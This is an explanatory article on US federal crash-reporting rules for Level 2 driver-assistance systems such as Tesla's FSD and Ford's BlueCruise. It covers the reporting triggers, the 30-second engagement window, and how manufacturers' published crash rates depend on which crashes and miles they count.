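# Crash-reporting rules for Level 2 driver-assistance systems and the crash statistics manufacturers publish

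## Level 2 driver assistance and the two kinds of crash record

A Level 2 system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver must keep watching the road. Millions of cars in the United States have one. A crash that happens while a driver is using such a system, or just after, can appear in two different records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, keeps one. Since 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order) has required named companies to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use shortly before the impact. Manufacturers, above all Tesla, keep the other record and publish it as an average, usually miles driven per crash. Journalists, investors and drivers often quote the two together, although they count different crashes and serve different purposes.

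### Levels of automation

NHTSA's rules use a scale of driving automation levels that SAE International, an engineering standards body, drew up. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines Levels 1 to 5 by how the system and the human divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | All of the driving |
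| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Stay fully engaged in driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at once, in some circumstances | Stay fully engaged in driving |
| 3 | All of the driving, in some circumstances | Take over when the system signals |
| 4 | All of the driving, in certain circumstances | Nothing, within those circumstances |
| 5 | All of the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

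NHTSA groups Levels 3, 4 and 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS does the whole driving task when it is on, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A system that looks very capable to a passenger can still be Level 2, because the boundary between Level 2 and an ADS depends on who has to watch the road. NHTSA also treats a prototype as an ADS if its developer means it to become one, even when a safety operator sits at the wheel throughout the test.

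Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system even though it changes lanes, follows a navigation route, stops at intersections and turns left and right on city streets. Tesla tells buyers on its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that none of this replaces them as the driver. The Model Y owner's manual states, "You are driving Model Y at all times."

Tesla's older Level 2 product, Autopilot, combined lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. Tesla dropped Autopilot from new cars in the United States in early 2026, as Edmunds reported in *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, and in Canada too, according to TechSpot. New cars in both countries come with only the cruise control, which makes them Level 1 unless the owner pays for FSD. Autopilot still matters for the crash records because older cars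 have it. Tesla sells FSD under its old name in the United States, for $99 a month, but renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. The fullest public account of BlueCruise is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major accidents. BlueCruise stays on only while the car detects lane lines on both sides, the car is in the middle of its lane, and the driver is looking ahead. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze.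 If the driver looks away for five seconds, the system gives a warning, then louder ones, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it.

One crash in that investigation shows what "fully engaged" means in practice. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit a stationary Honda on a Texas interstate at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid false alarms and sudden braking. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, did not activate either. The Ford's driver was responsible for spotting the Honda, but he mostly looked at the navigation screen in the last five seconds.

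### How a system stops controlling the car

Nobody took over in the Texas crash, so BlueCruise belongs in any account of it. Many other crashes involve a disengagement, the moment when the system stops controlling the car. On a Tesla with FSD active, the driver can disengage the system by pressing the brake pedal or steering manually. Depending on the model, the driver can also push the gear stalk up or press a scroll wheel on the steering wheel.

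Manufacturers differ in which driver actions disengage the system, and this affects what a car's data show after a crash. In hands-free mode, Ford's BlueCruise tolerates some steering by the driver and stays on as long as the car remains in its lane. It can also switch from hands-free to hands-required mode, for example when the driver accelerates past 80 mph. This is not a disengagement, because the system still steers and controls speed. Gear Live (2026) described a recent exception to Tesla's own rule. During a new FSD manoeuvre for swerving around an obstacle, pressing the brake pedal adds braking without cancelling the system, and only forceful steering cancels it. A driver could therefore brake hard during the manoeuvre, hit something, and still have FSD in control.

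The system can also disengage on its own. BlueCruise does so when it loses the lane lines, and lane closures or narrowed lanes usually have the same effect. The best-known examples involve Autopilot. In June 2022 NHTSA described 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had aborted control less than one second before the first impact. Critics suspected Tesla of switching the system off so that it could blame the driver. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, gave a more mundane explanation in Streetsblog (2022), saying that engineers normally design cars to turn off functions such as cruise control just before a collision while leaving automatic emergency braking on. Emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, which fits his explanation fairly well but doesn't establish what anyone at Tesla intended.

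If Autopilot aborts in the last second before a crash, for whatever reason, a record based only on the moment of impact would count the human as driving, even though Autopilot had steered the car into the crash. Anyone who keeps a record of Level 2 crashes therefore has to check whether the system was on during some period before impact, and someone has to decide how long that period should be.

If a system drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact but still hits it, most people would count the crash against the system. If a driver switches the system off at a highway exit and runs a red light 20 seconds later, the system probably had nothing to do with the crash, though a driver who has just stopped supervising may still be inattentive. A harder case to judge is one where the system turns into the wrong lane and the driver struggles for eight seconds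 to get out before an oncoming car hits them. A short look-back, the period before a crash in which use of the system counts, might miss this last crash, while a long one would also include the red-light crash.

In a later analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA had enough data in 109 cases to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of those cases and for more than ten seconds in 19.

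NHTSA set this look-back, hereafter the engagement window, at 30 seconds. Tesla uses five seconds in its published statistics, a rule that Koopman discusses in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Both windows are long enough to catch a last-second abort, so the argument is about crashes that happen between five and 30 seconds after the system disengages. Tesla also used a five-second cutoff in an earlier version of its Safety Score, which predicts collisions from a driver's habits. That version left out all driving with FSD, Autosteer or cruise control active, plus the five seconds after the driver or the system ended it.

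### Reports for finding defects

NHTSA collects reports on individual crashes. A company named in the General Order must file a report within five days of hearing of a crash that had a Level 2 system in use during the order's time window and a serious enough outcome, such as a death or an airbag deployment. The company must file even if it has not verified what it heard. NHTSA expects about 3,700 of these reports a year from roughly 43 companies.

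The General Order is meant to find defects. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice on renewing the programme, NHTSA called the order "an early-warning mechanism" and wrote that it had not designed the programme for like-for-like comparison of technologies. Some commenters wanted the programme to collect fleet mileage as well. NHTSA declined, saying this would change the programme's focus and add to its burden, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates. The public data are therefore not adjusted for how many cars a company has on the road or how far they travel, as the agency warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer with more reports than its rival may have more cars, or cars that send it more data.

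This matters less for finding defects. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how FSD copes with poor visibility, and the opening document identified four crashes reported under the General Order. Four similar crashes can be reason enough to look for a fault, however many miles the fleet has covered without such a crash. A year later the agency opened another investigation, into FSD running red lights and driving against traffic. General Order reports helped prompt it, along with owners' complaints and media reports, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). That investigation was based on 58 incidents and covered an estimated 2.9 million cars.

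A fleet-wide average would have hidden the four poor-visibility crashes. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company offers European regulators to support its exemption requests, puts FSD's 2025 mileage at nearly 2 billion miles. Four crashes over that distance come to about one per 500 million miles, far too few to noticeably change the average.

### Rates for showing safety

Manufacturers publish crash rates to persuade people that driving with their systems is safe. Tesla advertises FSD to customers with the claim of "7x fewer major and minor collisions", and the European dashboard uses collision rates as regulatory evidence. Tesla has a commercial interest in the results and writes the counting rules itself. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Tesla has mileage data that NHTSA lacks, but readers need to know the rules before the figures mean much.

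A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven:

12 crashes ÷ 60 million miles = 0.2 crashes per million miles, or one crash per 5 million miles.

Tesla publishes its crash rate as miles per crash, so a higher number is better. How good the rate looks depends on which crashes and miles Tesla counts and what it compares the rate with.

If a stricter counting rule removed four of the 12 crashes, the same cars on the same roads would have a reported rate of one crash per 7.5 million miles. The engagement window and a minimum severity can both remove crashes in this way. Tesla's headline figure covers what it calls major collisions, in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

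The choice of miles also affects the crash rate, and its effect is easier to overlook. Suppose that 40 million of the 60 million miles were on highways, with four crashes, and 20 million were on other roads, with eight. The rate is then one crash per 10 million miles on highways and one per 2.5 million elsewhere. The next year, the system performs as before on each kind of road, but drivers use it more on highways, for 50 million miles against 10 million elsewhere. It has five highway crashes and four others, so the overall rate improves from one crash per 5 million miles to one per 6.7 million.

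The comparison rate, which is the crash rate for other driving that a manufacturer compares with its own, can matter most of all. In February 2026 Drive Tesla Canada reported the figures Tesla was using. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on had more than 16,000 major collisions in about 35 billion miles, or one per 2.2 million miles. Manually driven Teslas without those features had one per 855,000 miles, and Tesla's estimate for all US driving was one per 660,000 miles. These three rates are 2.3, 5.8 and 7.6 times the rate of the invented system, which has one crash per 5 million miles.

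Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars "the most direct and statistically valid", since the data come from the same fleet through the same channels. But the "7x safer" claim on its German sales page is relative to the estimated US average, according to the claim's footnote, as Lambert noted. On its European dashboard, Tesla reports major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower than those of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, which means the manual rates are 1.7 to 3.2 times as high.

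## Which Level 2 crashes must be reported

A Level 2 crash enters NHTSA's record only if some company has a duty to report it. NHTSA set out the current duty in the Third Amended General Order, which it issued on 24 April 2025 and which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Has NHTSA named the company in the order, and did that company make or import the car or its Level 2 system?
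2. Was the car involved in a crash, as the order defines one?
3. Did the crash happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States or one of its territories?
4. Was the Level 2 system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended?
5. Did the crash have at least one of four outcomes, or triggers: a death, a person's transport to hospital for treatment, a strike of a vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment?

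The clock starts when the company has notice of the crash, meaning information from any source, verified or not.

### Companies, crashes and roads

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it, not to drivers. The service list had 106 companies in May 2026, including carmakers such as Ford and General Motors, suppliers such as Bosch and Mobileye, and comma.ai, a small company whose add-on device steers and controls the speed of other manufacturers' cars. Comma.ai must report crashes that happen with its device engaged, because the order covers any vehicle fitted with a listed company's equipment or software.

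A crash is any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. Even a scratched bumper counts. A car with a Level 2 system can be involved without touching anything, if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. Suppose a Tesla on Autopilot brakes hard on a highway with nothing ahead of it, and the driver behind swerves into a barrier and breaks an arm. If that driver blames the Tesla and goes to hospital by ambulance, Tesla has to report the crash, even if it thinks the driver was following too closely.

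NHTSA kept this definition in 2026 despite concerns from several commenters. The agency wants a broad, objective test so that companies make fewer judgement calls about what counts as a crash. It also declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The order therefore doesn't cover a car that runs a red light and hits nothing, and NHTSA has to learn of it in other ways, such as a complaint from the owner.

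Crashes on closed test tracks or abroad don't have to be reported. The order doesn't define "publicly accessible", so there is some doubt about whether crashes in places such as shopping-centre car parks must be reported.

### The four triggers

A trigger can concern any person or vehicle in the crash. It need not involve the car with the Level 2 system or anyone inside it:

- **Death:** a car on BlueCruise kills the driver of the vehicle it hits, as in the Texas crash.
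- **Transport to hospital:** a car on FSD turns across an oncoming van, and an ambulance takes the van's passenger to hospital with a broken wrist.
- **Strike of a vulnerable road user:** a car on FSD knocks over a cyclist, who gets up unhurt.
- **Airbag deployment:** a car on Super Cruise sideswipes a pickup, which hits the median and fires its own airbags, while those in the first car stay packed.

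The hospital trigger requires transport for medical treatment of an injury, so first aid at the roadside does not count. A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This includes pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and motorcyclists, and the order also includes people on all-terrain vehicles and tractors. Striking one of these people is a trigger even if no one is injured.

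Companies most often have to report a Level 2 crash because an airbag deployed, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group. This is probably because airbags deploy in many crashes where nobody is hurt badly enough to go to the hospital.

### Wider duties for automated driving

A tow-away is a fifth reporting trigger for ADS crashes, but not for Level 2 crashes. For example, a car runs wide on a bend at 25 mph, scrapes along a guardrail, breaks a wheel and has to be towed, but nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys. The company has five days to report the crash if an ADS was driving, but no company has to report it if a Level 2 system was steering.

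Companies must also report an ADS crash that causes only property damage, by the 15th of the following month, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS car struck another vehicle or object. A company must therefore report a robotaxi that clips a parked car's mirror, but not a car that does the same on FSD. In practice, the only ADS property-damage crashes exempt from reporting are those in which another vehicle hits the ADS car and is likely to cause no more than $1,000 in damage.

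These extra duties produce a lot of reports. NHTSA expects about 5,425 initial reports of ADS crashes a year, of which 2,615, or 48 percent, are monthly property-damage reports. It expects 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes, although far more cars have Level 2 systems. The two totals cover different sets of crashes, so they don't show which technology crashes more.

NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that an ADS has no driver watching over it and so warrants closer oversight. That reasonably explains why companies have never had to file property-damage reports for Level 2 crashes. It explains less well why the rules for tow-aways now differ, since a tow-away triggered a report for both kinds of system until June 2025. NHTSA says of the 2025 changes overall that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations.

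### Four versions of the order

NHTSA's original *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) gave companies one day to report a crash that met any of its reporting triggers. Six weeks later, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed only the filing method, from a PDF form to a web portal. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) made the first substantive changes. Early in 2025, some speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but NHTSA eased it instead.

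| In force from | First report of a Level 2 crash | Triggers for a Level 2 crash | Several companies, same crash | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | One day | Death, hospital, airbag, tow-away, any involvement of a vulnerable road user | Each reports | On day 10, then monthly if there is material news |
| August 2021 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| May 2023 | One day for death, hospital or a vulnerable road user; five days for an airbag or tow-away alone | Unchanged | Each reports, even if another already has | On day 10 for one-day reports; monthly if there is material news |
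| June 2025 | Five days | Death, hospital, airbag, strike of a vulnerable road user | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information | Monthly, only if one of nine listed items changes |

Under the 2025 version, a tow-away no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, and the "involvement" of a vulnerable road user no longer does so unless that person was struck. Under the earlier versions, if a cyclist wobbled into a lane and caused two cars to collide, the crash was reportable even if neither car touched the cyclist and nobody was hurt. That crash is now reportable only if it meets another trigger. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

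NHTSA explained the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), a filing for the White House budget office. The one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, whether or not the order required it. Companies had also complained that a one-day deadline produced inaccurate reports. If this account is right, the agency lost little by waiting four more days. It still wants the first report within five days because evidence can disappear.

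The five days are calendar days, and a weekend doesn't extend them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for business days, but NHTSA refused, noting that companies can file early. A company that doesn't have all the facts must file what it has. If it later learns something materially new about one of the nine items, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The items include whether the system was engaged, the worst injury alleged and which airbags fired. NHTSA expects updates for about 9 percent of Level 2 reports.

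NHTSA dropped two other requirements in 2025. Until then, every named company had to file at least one report a month, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. Several companies, such as a carmaker and the supplier of its driving software, could also have to report the same crash. NHTSA found that these duplicates added little and sometimes confused staff, who did not always realise at once that a report concerned a crash they already knew about. With all the changes, NHTSA's estimate of the time companies spend on the order, for Level 2 and ADS crashes together, fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

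### Legal basis and penalties

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act lets NHTSA require any person to file reports or answer specific questions "by general or special order". NHTSA relies on that power for its crash-reporting order, and on its authority to treat driver-assistance and automated driving systems as motor vehicle equipment, which manufacturers must recall if it has a safety defect. An order is quicker to issue than a regulation because the agency doesn't have to publish a draft and answer public comments first. It binds only those who receive it, so NHTSA attaches a service list.

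NHTSA already had a reporting programme for manufacturers, Early Warning Reporting, but it was poorly suited to tracking Level 2 crashes. Manufacturers file those reports quarterly, and they report a death or injury only when someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports also don't identify which cars have a Level 2 system.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can have to pay a civil penalty of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. The total for one series of related violations can't exceed $139,356,994. In 2021 the figures were $22,992 and $114,954,525. At the full daily rate, a company that reported 50 crashes 100 days late each would reach the current maximum. NHTSA can also refer a case to the Department of Justice, which can sue to make the company comply. NHTSA can still act on failures to report under the earlier versions, such as a missed tow-away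 report from 2024, even though the tow-away trigger has since been removed.

### How many reports, and how much work

NHTSA estimates that companies will file 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, an average of 86 each. NHTSA acknowledges that this average means little because some companies will file far more than others. The agency allows two hours per report, one for an engineer and one split between two managers and a lawyer. That comes to 7,396 hours a year for the industry, at a cost of roughly $936,000. NHTSA expects to review three-quarters of all reports, including ADS reports, in 15 minutes each.

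NHTSA at first thought 3,704 reports was on the high side, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls it an undercount. The group notes that Level 2 features were in about a quarter of 2021 models and a third of 2023 models, and that by 2025 buyers could get hands-on versions in roughly half of new vehicles. Its larger complaint is that reports are the wrong thing to count, because a manufacturer has to check every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year through Early Warning Reporting.

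NHTSA has the better evidence on the number of reports because it receives them, and in May 2026 it said that the estimate was consistent with what had come in under the 2025 rules. But the Alliance has a point about the work. NHTSA's two hours cover compiling and submitting a report, so they leave out the crashes that a company checks and then doesn't report. If each of those 18,000 claims took half an hour to check, the total would be 9,000 hours, more than NHTSA allows for writing every Level 2 report. Half an hour is only an illustration, though, and many of the claims concern cars without a Level 2 system.

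### The 2026 renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, before it collects information in this way. OMB gave the General Order a six-month emergency approval on 30 June 2021, a day after NHTSA asked for one (NHTSA, 2021). On 6 March 2023, OMB extended the approval for three years.

Those three years ended in March 2026. On 4 March, NHTSA published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for comments by 4 May on extending a "currently approved" collection. In its second notice, on 26 May, it asked for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, the term for one whose approval has run out.

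The first notice drew fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported keeping the order but asked for changes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to continuing the order in its current form and wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from it. It argued that systems that leave the driver in control should carry no reporting duty, and that NHTSA would still have Early Warning Reporting, owners' complaints and its power to order recalls.

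NHTSA refused, replying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that the technology was still changing. The two sides disagree partly about whether a driver's mistake can also be the manufacturer's problem. The Alliance treats the driver's responsibility as a reason not to collect reports, while NHTSA uses the reports, among other things, to judge whether manufacturers design their systems for foreseeable misuse. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the order described drivers' over-reliance as a possible sign of a defect, citing a 1975 ruling about General Motors pickups in which the court accepted that failures caused by foreseeable misuse could support a finding of defect. On that view, NHTSA needs reports of crashes in which the driver wasn't watching the road.

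The Alliance's other sources wouldn't fully replace the reports. Early Warning Reporting has the gaps described above, and complaints depend on owners choosing to file them. Complaints helped prompt the red-light investigation of FSD, but General Order reports were the source for the four crashes behind the poor-visibility investigation.

NHTSA left the order unchanged and sent the request to OMB, which does not appear to have published a decision since. Federal regulations in the eCFR bar an agency from collecting information without a currently valid OMB control number, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks one. The Act also protects people from penalties for not responding. A company that NHTSA fined over a report due during the gap in approval could therefore argue that it had owed no report, though NHTSA might dispute that. OMB's *Appendix D* (2024), which lists agencies'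 violations of the Act, counts a renewal request submitted after the expiry date as a violation.

The lapse seems to have made little practical difference. In June 2026, about two months after the three years ended, NHTSA still had the order on its website, along with crash data up to 15 May. At least some companies had evidently kept reporting.

### The plan for a regulation

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). While the 2023 version was in force, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a client note from the law firm Honigman, reported that NHTSA would publish a proposal that November. NHTSA had not done so by May 2026, when it wrote only of what might happen "if a proposed rule is published", and there is no sign of a proposal since.

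A regulation would suit both NHTSA and the Alliance in some ways. It would not expire every three years, and NHTSA would have to publish a draft and respond to comments on its substance, including the choice of triggers, before adopting it. The Alliance wants that process because it thinks a reporting system that will soon cover most new cars is too large for the agency to impose by order. NHTSA has put off some disputes until it writes a regulation, including the one over the engagement window. Unless NHTSA renews or replaces the current order, the duty to report ends in April 2028.

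## The 30-second engagement window

A Level 2 crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. One second of use in that window is enough, even if the system was off at impact. Nobody has to decide at this stage whether the system contributed to the crash.

### One crash, three disengagements

Suppose a driver using FSD at 70 mph on a highway taps the brake, which cancels the system, and then holds her speed with the accelerator. She later hits a stopped van and her airbags deploy, which is one of the triggers for reporting a crash. Whether Tesla has to report this crash depends on how long before the impact she cancelled FSD.

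| FSD cancelled | Distance still to travel at 70 mph | Inside the 30-second window? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before impact | 308 feet | Yes |
| 12 seconds before impact | 1,232 feet | Yes |
| 40 seconds before impact | 4,107 feet | No |

If the driver braked and took over from FSD three seconds before the crash, FSD had driven her most of the way there, and she may have braked because she had just seen the van. Both NHTSA's 30-second rule and Tesla's five-second rule count this crash. If she took over 12 seconds before, the van was almost a quarter of a mile away, several times the distance a car needs to stop on a dry road. An attentive driver would have stopped, so either she was inattentive or something else went wrong. NHTSA's rule counts this crash, but Tesla's doesn't. If she took over 40 seconds before, neither rule counts it.

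In 30 seconds, a car travels a quarter of a mile at 30 mph and nearly six-tenths of a mile at 70 mph. On a highway, the driver is usually still in the same lane among much the same traffic after that time. In a city, a quarter of a mile can include several intersections and a turn or two, so a driver who cancelled the system 25 seconds ago may be dealing with a very different situation.

### Refused and aborted attempts

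If the driver in the 40-second case tries to switch FSD back on 20 seconds before impact and it doesn't engage, the crash becomes reportable, even though no system steered the car in the last 40 seconds.

NHTSA added a definition of "engaged" to the General Order in its second amendment, which took effect on 15 May 2023. The term includes any attempt to hand partial or full control to a system within the 30-second window, even if the attempt was "rejected, aborted, or underway". *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023), a client note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists the definition among the amendment's key changes. NHTSA kept it in the 2025 version of the order.

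The definition makes sense for an agency looking for defects. A driver might press the button, miss the chime that means the system did not engage, and take her hands off the wheel, leaving nobody steering the car. If several drivers of the same model do this, the fault may lie in how the car signals that the system is not on. The definition works less well for calculating a crash rate, because an unsuccessful attempt to engage the system can add a crash to the count without adding any miles driven on the system.

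It can also be hard to show that a system was on 20 seconds before a crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) pointed out that many event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash, do not go back 30 seconds. It had asked NHTSA whether manufacturers would have to extend their recordings, and later said it needed no further clarification. The order requires companies to report what they have notice of, and its definition of engagement does not require recording. Evidence of a disengagement early in the window therefore often has to come from other logs in the car or from the driver.

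### Aborts just before impact

The last-second aborts described earlier come from NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which upgraded the agency's investigation of Autopilot. The average of less than one second before impact covers all 16 crashes. NHTSA gave no times for individual crashes and did not explain what caused the aborts.

Futurism called the report a bombshell and wrote that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear Autopilot. Autopilot's aborts are well documented, but there are good reasons to doubt the popular claim that they are meant to shift blame to the driver.

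Turning Autopilot off a second before impact wouldn't keep a crash out of the statistics, because that is well within NHTSA's 30-second window and also within the five-second window Tesla uses for its own figures. NHTSA treated all 16 as Autopilot crashes despite the aborts, and it learned of two of them, in Belmont, California, and Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, from Tesla's reply to an information request. The rest of the sequence also fits Koopman's more ordinary explanation, that engineers design cruise control to shut off and leave the emergency functions running. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, before any emergency braking began.

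The suspicion has a sound basis, though, because a company could truthfully say that Autopilot was off at impact even if it had shut off only one second earlier. At 70 mph a car covers about 103 feet in that second, so the driver can do almost nothing to avoid the crash.

In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 crashes, and none of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. According to the cars' sensors, all 11 had their hands on the wheel. Nine received no visual or audible prompt to pay attention before the last minute, and four of those received none during the entire final stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers had apparently done what the car required of them without watching the road.

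These crashes are strong evidence for having a window, but they don't show that it should be 30 seconds long. A window of two or three seconds would probably have included most of them.

### Drivers who don't know which mode the car is in

A stronger reason for a longer window is mode confusion, when the driver is wrong about what the car is doing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which set out the results of the Autopilot investigation, describes a common way this happens. If the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer, the lane-keeping half of Autopilot, switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so it felt much as it had before, but it was no longer keeping itself in the lane.

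NHTSA examined 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail and found 55 in which the driver seemed to have cancelled Autosteer this way without meaning to, or without noticing. Typically the car drifted out of its lane and left the road. A less detailed review of 510 later crashes found another 56.

Of the first 55 crashes, 43 came less than five seconds after the override. A five-second window could miss the other 12, or 22 percent. NHTSA did not publish the times for those 12, so some may have been only slightly over five seconds. Still, a driver's mistaken belief that the car is steering can last longer than that, particularly on a straight road, where a car drifts slowly. The error began with the Level 2 system, so a defect investigator would want to know about the crash.

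In such a case the car has also dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, because it is controlling speed but not steering. If reporting depended only on the system's state at the moment of impact, crashes caused by confusion about Level 2 would count as Level 1 crashes and would not be reportable.

### How long it takes to regain control

NHTSA's other main reason is the time a driver needs to take over. A driver can brake quickly, but needs longer to become aware of what is around the car and steer smoothly. Researchers have measured this in driving simulators, mostly with systems more capable than Level 2.

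Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car on a motorway, sometimes watching the system and sometimes reading a magazine. When the car prompted them to take over, with no emergency ahead, they took between about two and nearly 26 seconds to respond. Their response times were longer and varied more when they had been reading. The slowest response would have used up most of NHTSA's 30-second window.

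*Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues, 2014) reports how drivers steered after a simulated car handed back control. The car did this either at regular, predictable intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. After about ten seconds, drivers who could predict the handover were steering more steadily than the others. But in both conditions, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their control of the car's position in the lane. By that measure, NHTSA's 30-second window is slightly too short.

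Neither result transfers directly to Level 2, because both experiments simulated cars that drivers were allowed to stop watching. A Level 2 driver has to keep watching throughout and should respond much faster. Unsteady steering in a simulator is also very different from a crash. The experiments are a better guide to Level 2 drivers who have stopped paying attention, and NHTSA's crash data suggest that there are many of them. In 135 Autopilot crashes where the agency could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

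Those late reactions also make a long window less necessary. A driver who does nothing until the last second has usually left the system on until then, so a five-second rule would catch the crash too. The case for the remaining 25 seconds depends on a smaller group of drivers who take over in time but don't regain proper control of the car. The simulator studies suggest that such drivers exist, but I know of no published count of the real crashes they account for.

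### Crashes the system did not cause

One objection to the 30-second window is that it can include crashes unrelated to the system, such as the earlier example of a red-light crash 20 seconds after a highway exit.

NHTSA's review of those 510 later crashes gives some idea of how often this happens, because the agency gathered them through General Order reports on Teslas between August 2022 and August 2023. It set aside 197 of them for three reasons.

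| NHTSA's finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle was at fault | 82 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot never fully engaged | 50 | 4 |
| Not enough information to tell | 65 | 1 |
| Kept for analysis | 313 | 5 |

Nearly two in five of the reported crashes, and nine of the 14 fatal ones, therefore gave NHTSA no clear evidence about Autopilot. Attributing every death in these reports to Autopilot gives far too high a number.

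Most of this has little to do with the length of the window. If another driver runs into a Tesla while Autopilot is on, the crash qualifies whether the rule covers the last 30 seconds, the last five seconds or only the moment of impact. A shorter window would mainly affect the 50 crashes in the second row, about one in ten, and perhaps some of the 65 that NHTSA could not classify. Among the 50, NHTSA did not separate crashes that happened long after a disengagement from those in which Autopilot was only partly on. For this review it also relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions and had video and data logs for only some of the crashes.

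For finding defects, missing a relevant crash is much worse than collecting an irrelevant one. An irrelevant report takes the company about two hours to prepare, by NHTSA's estimate, and the agency a few minutes to read. A missing report could delay the discovery of a fault in hundreds of thousands of cars. A statistician calculating a crash rate has no such reason to prefer too many crashes over too few, so a window that suits NHTSA may not suit a manufacturer's safety comparison.

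### Requests to shorten the window

Companies have objected to the 30-second window almost from the start. In 2021 Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, asked NHTSA to cut it to five seconds. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2021), saying that the change could keep it from learning about a potential defect and would not meaningfully reduce the companies' work.

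The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made the same request in May 2026, as a fallback in case NHTSA would not drop Level 2 reporting. It argued for consistency with rules abroad. UN Regulation 171, which covers such driver-assistance systems, requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the system of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on or had been on in the previous five seconds. A common window would let a manufacturer sort crashes the same way in the US and Europe. But the Alliance offered no evidence that five seconds is long enough to cover handovers or mode confusion. The change would also do little to reduce the work of checking every crash, which was the Alliance's main complaint, because a company has to look into a crash to learn when the system was last on.

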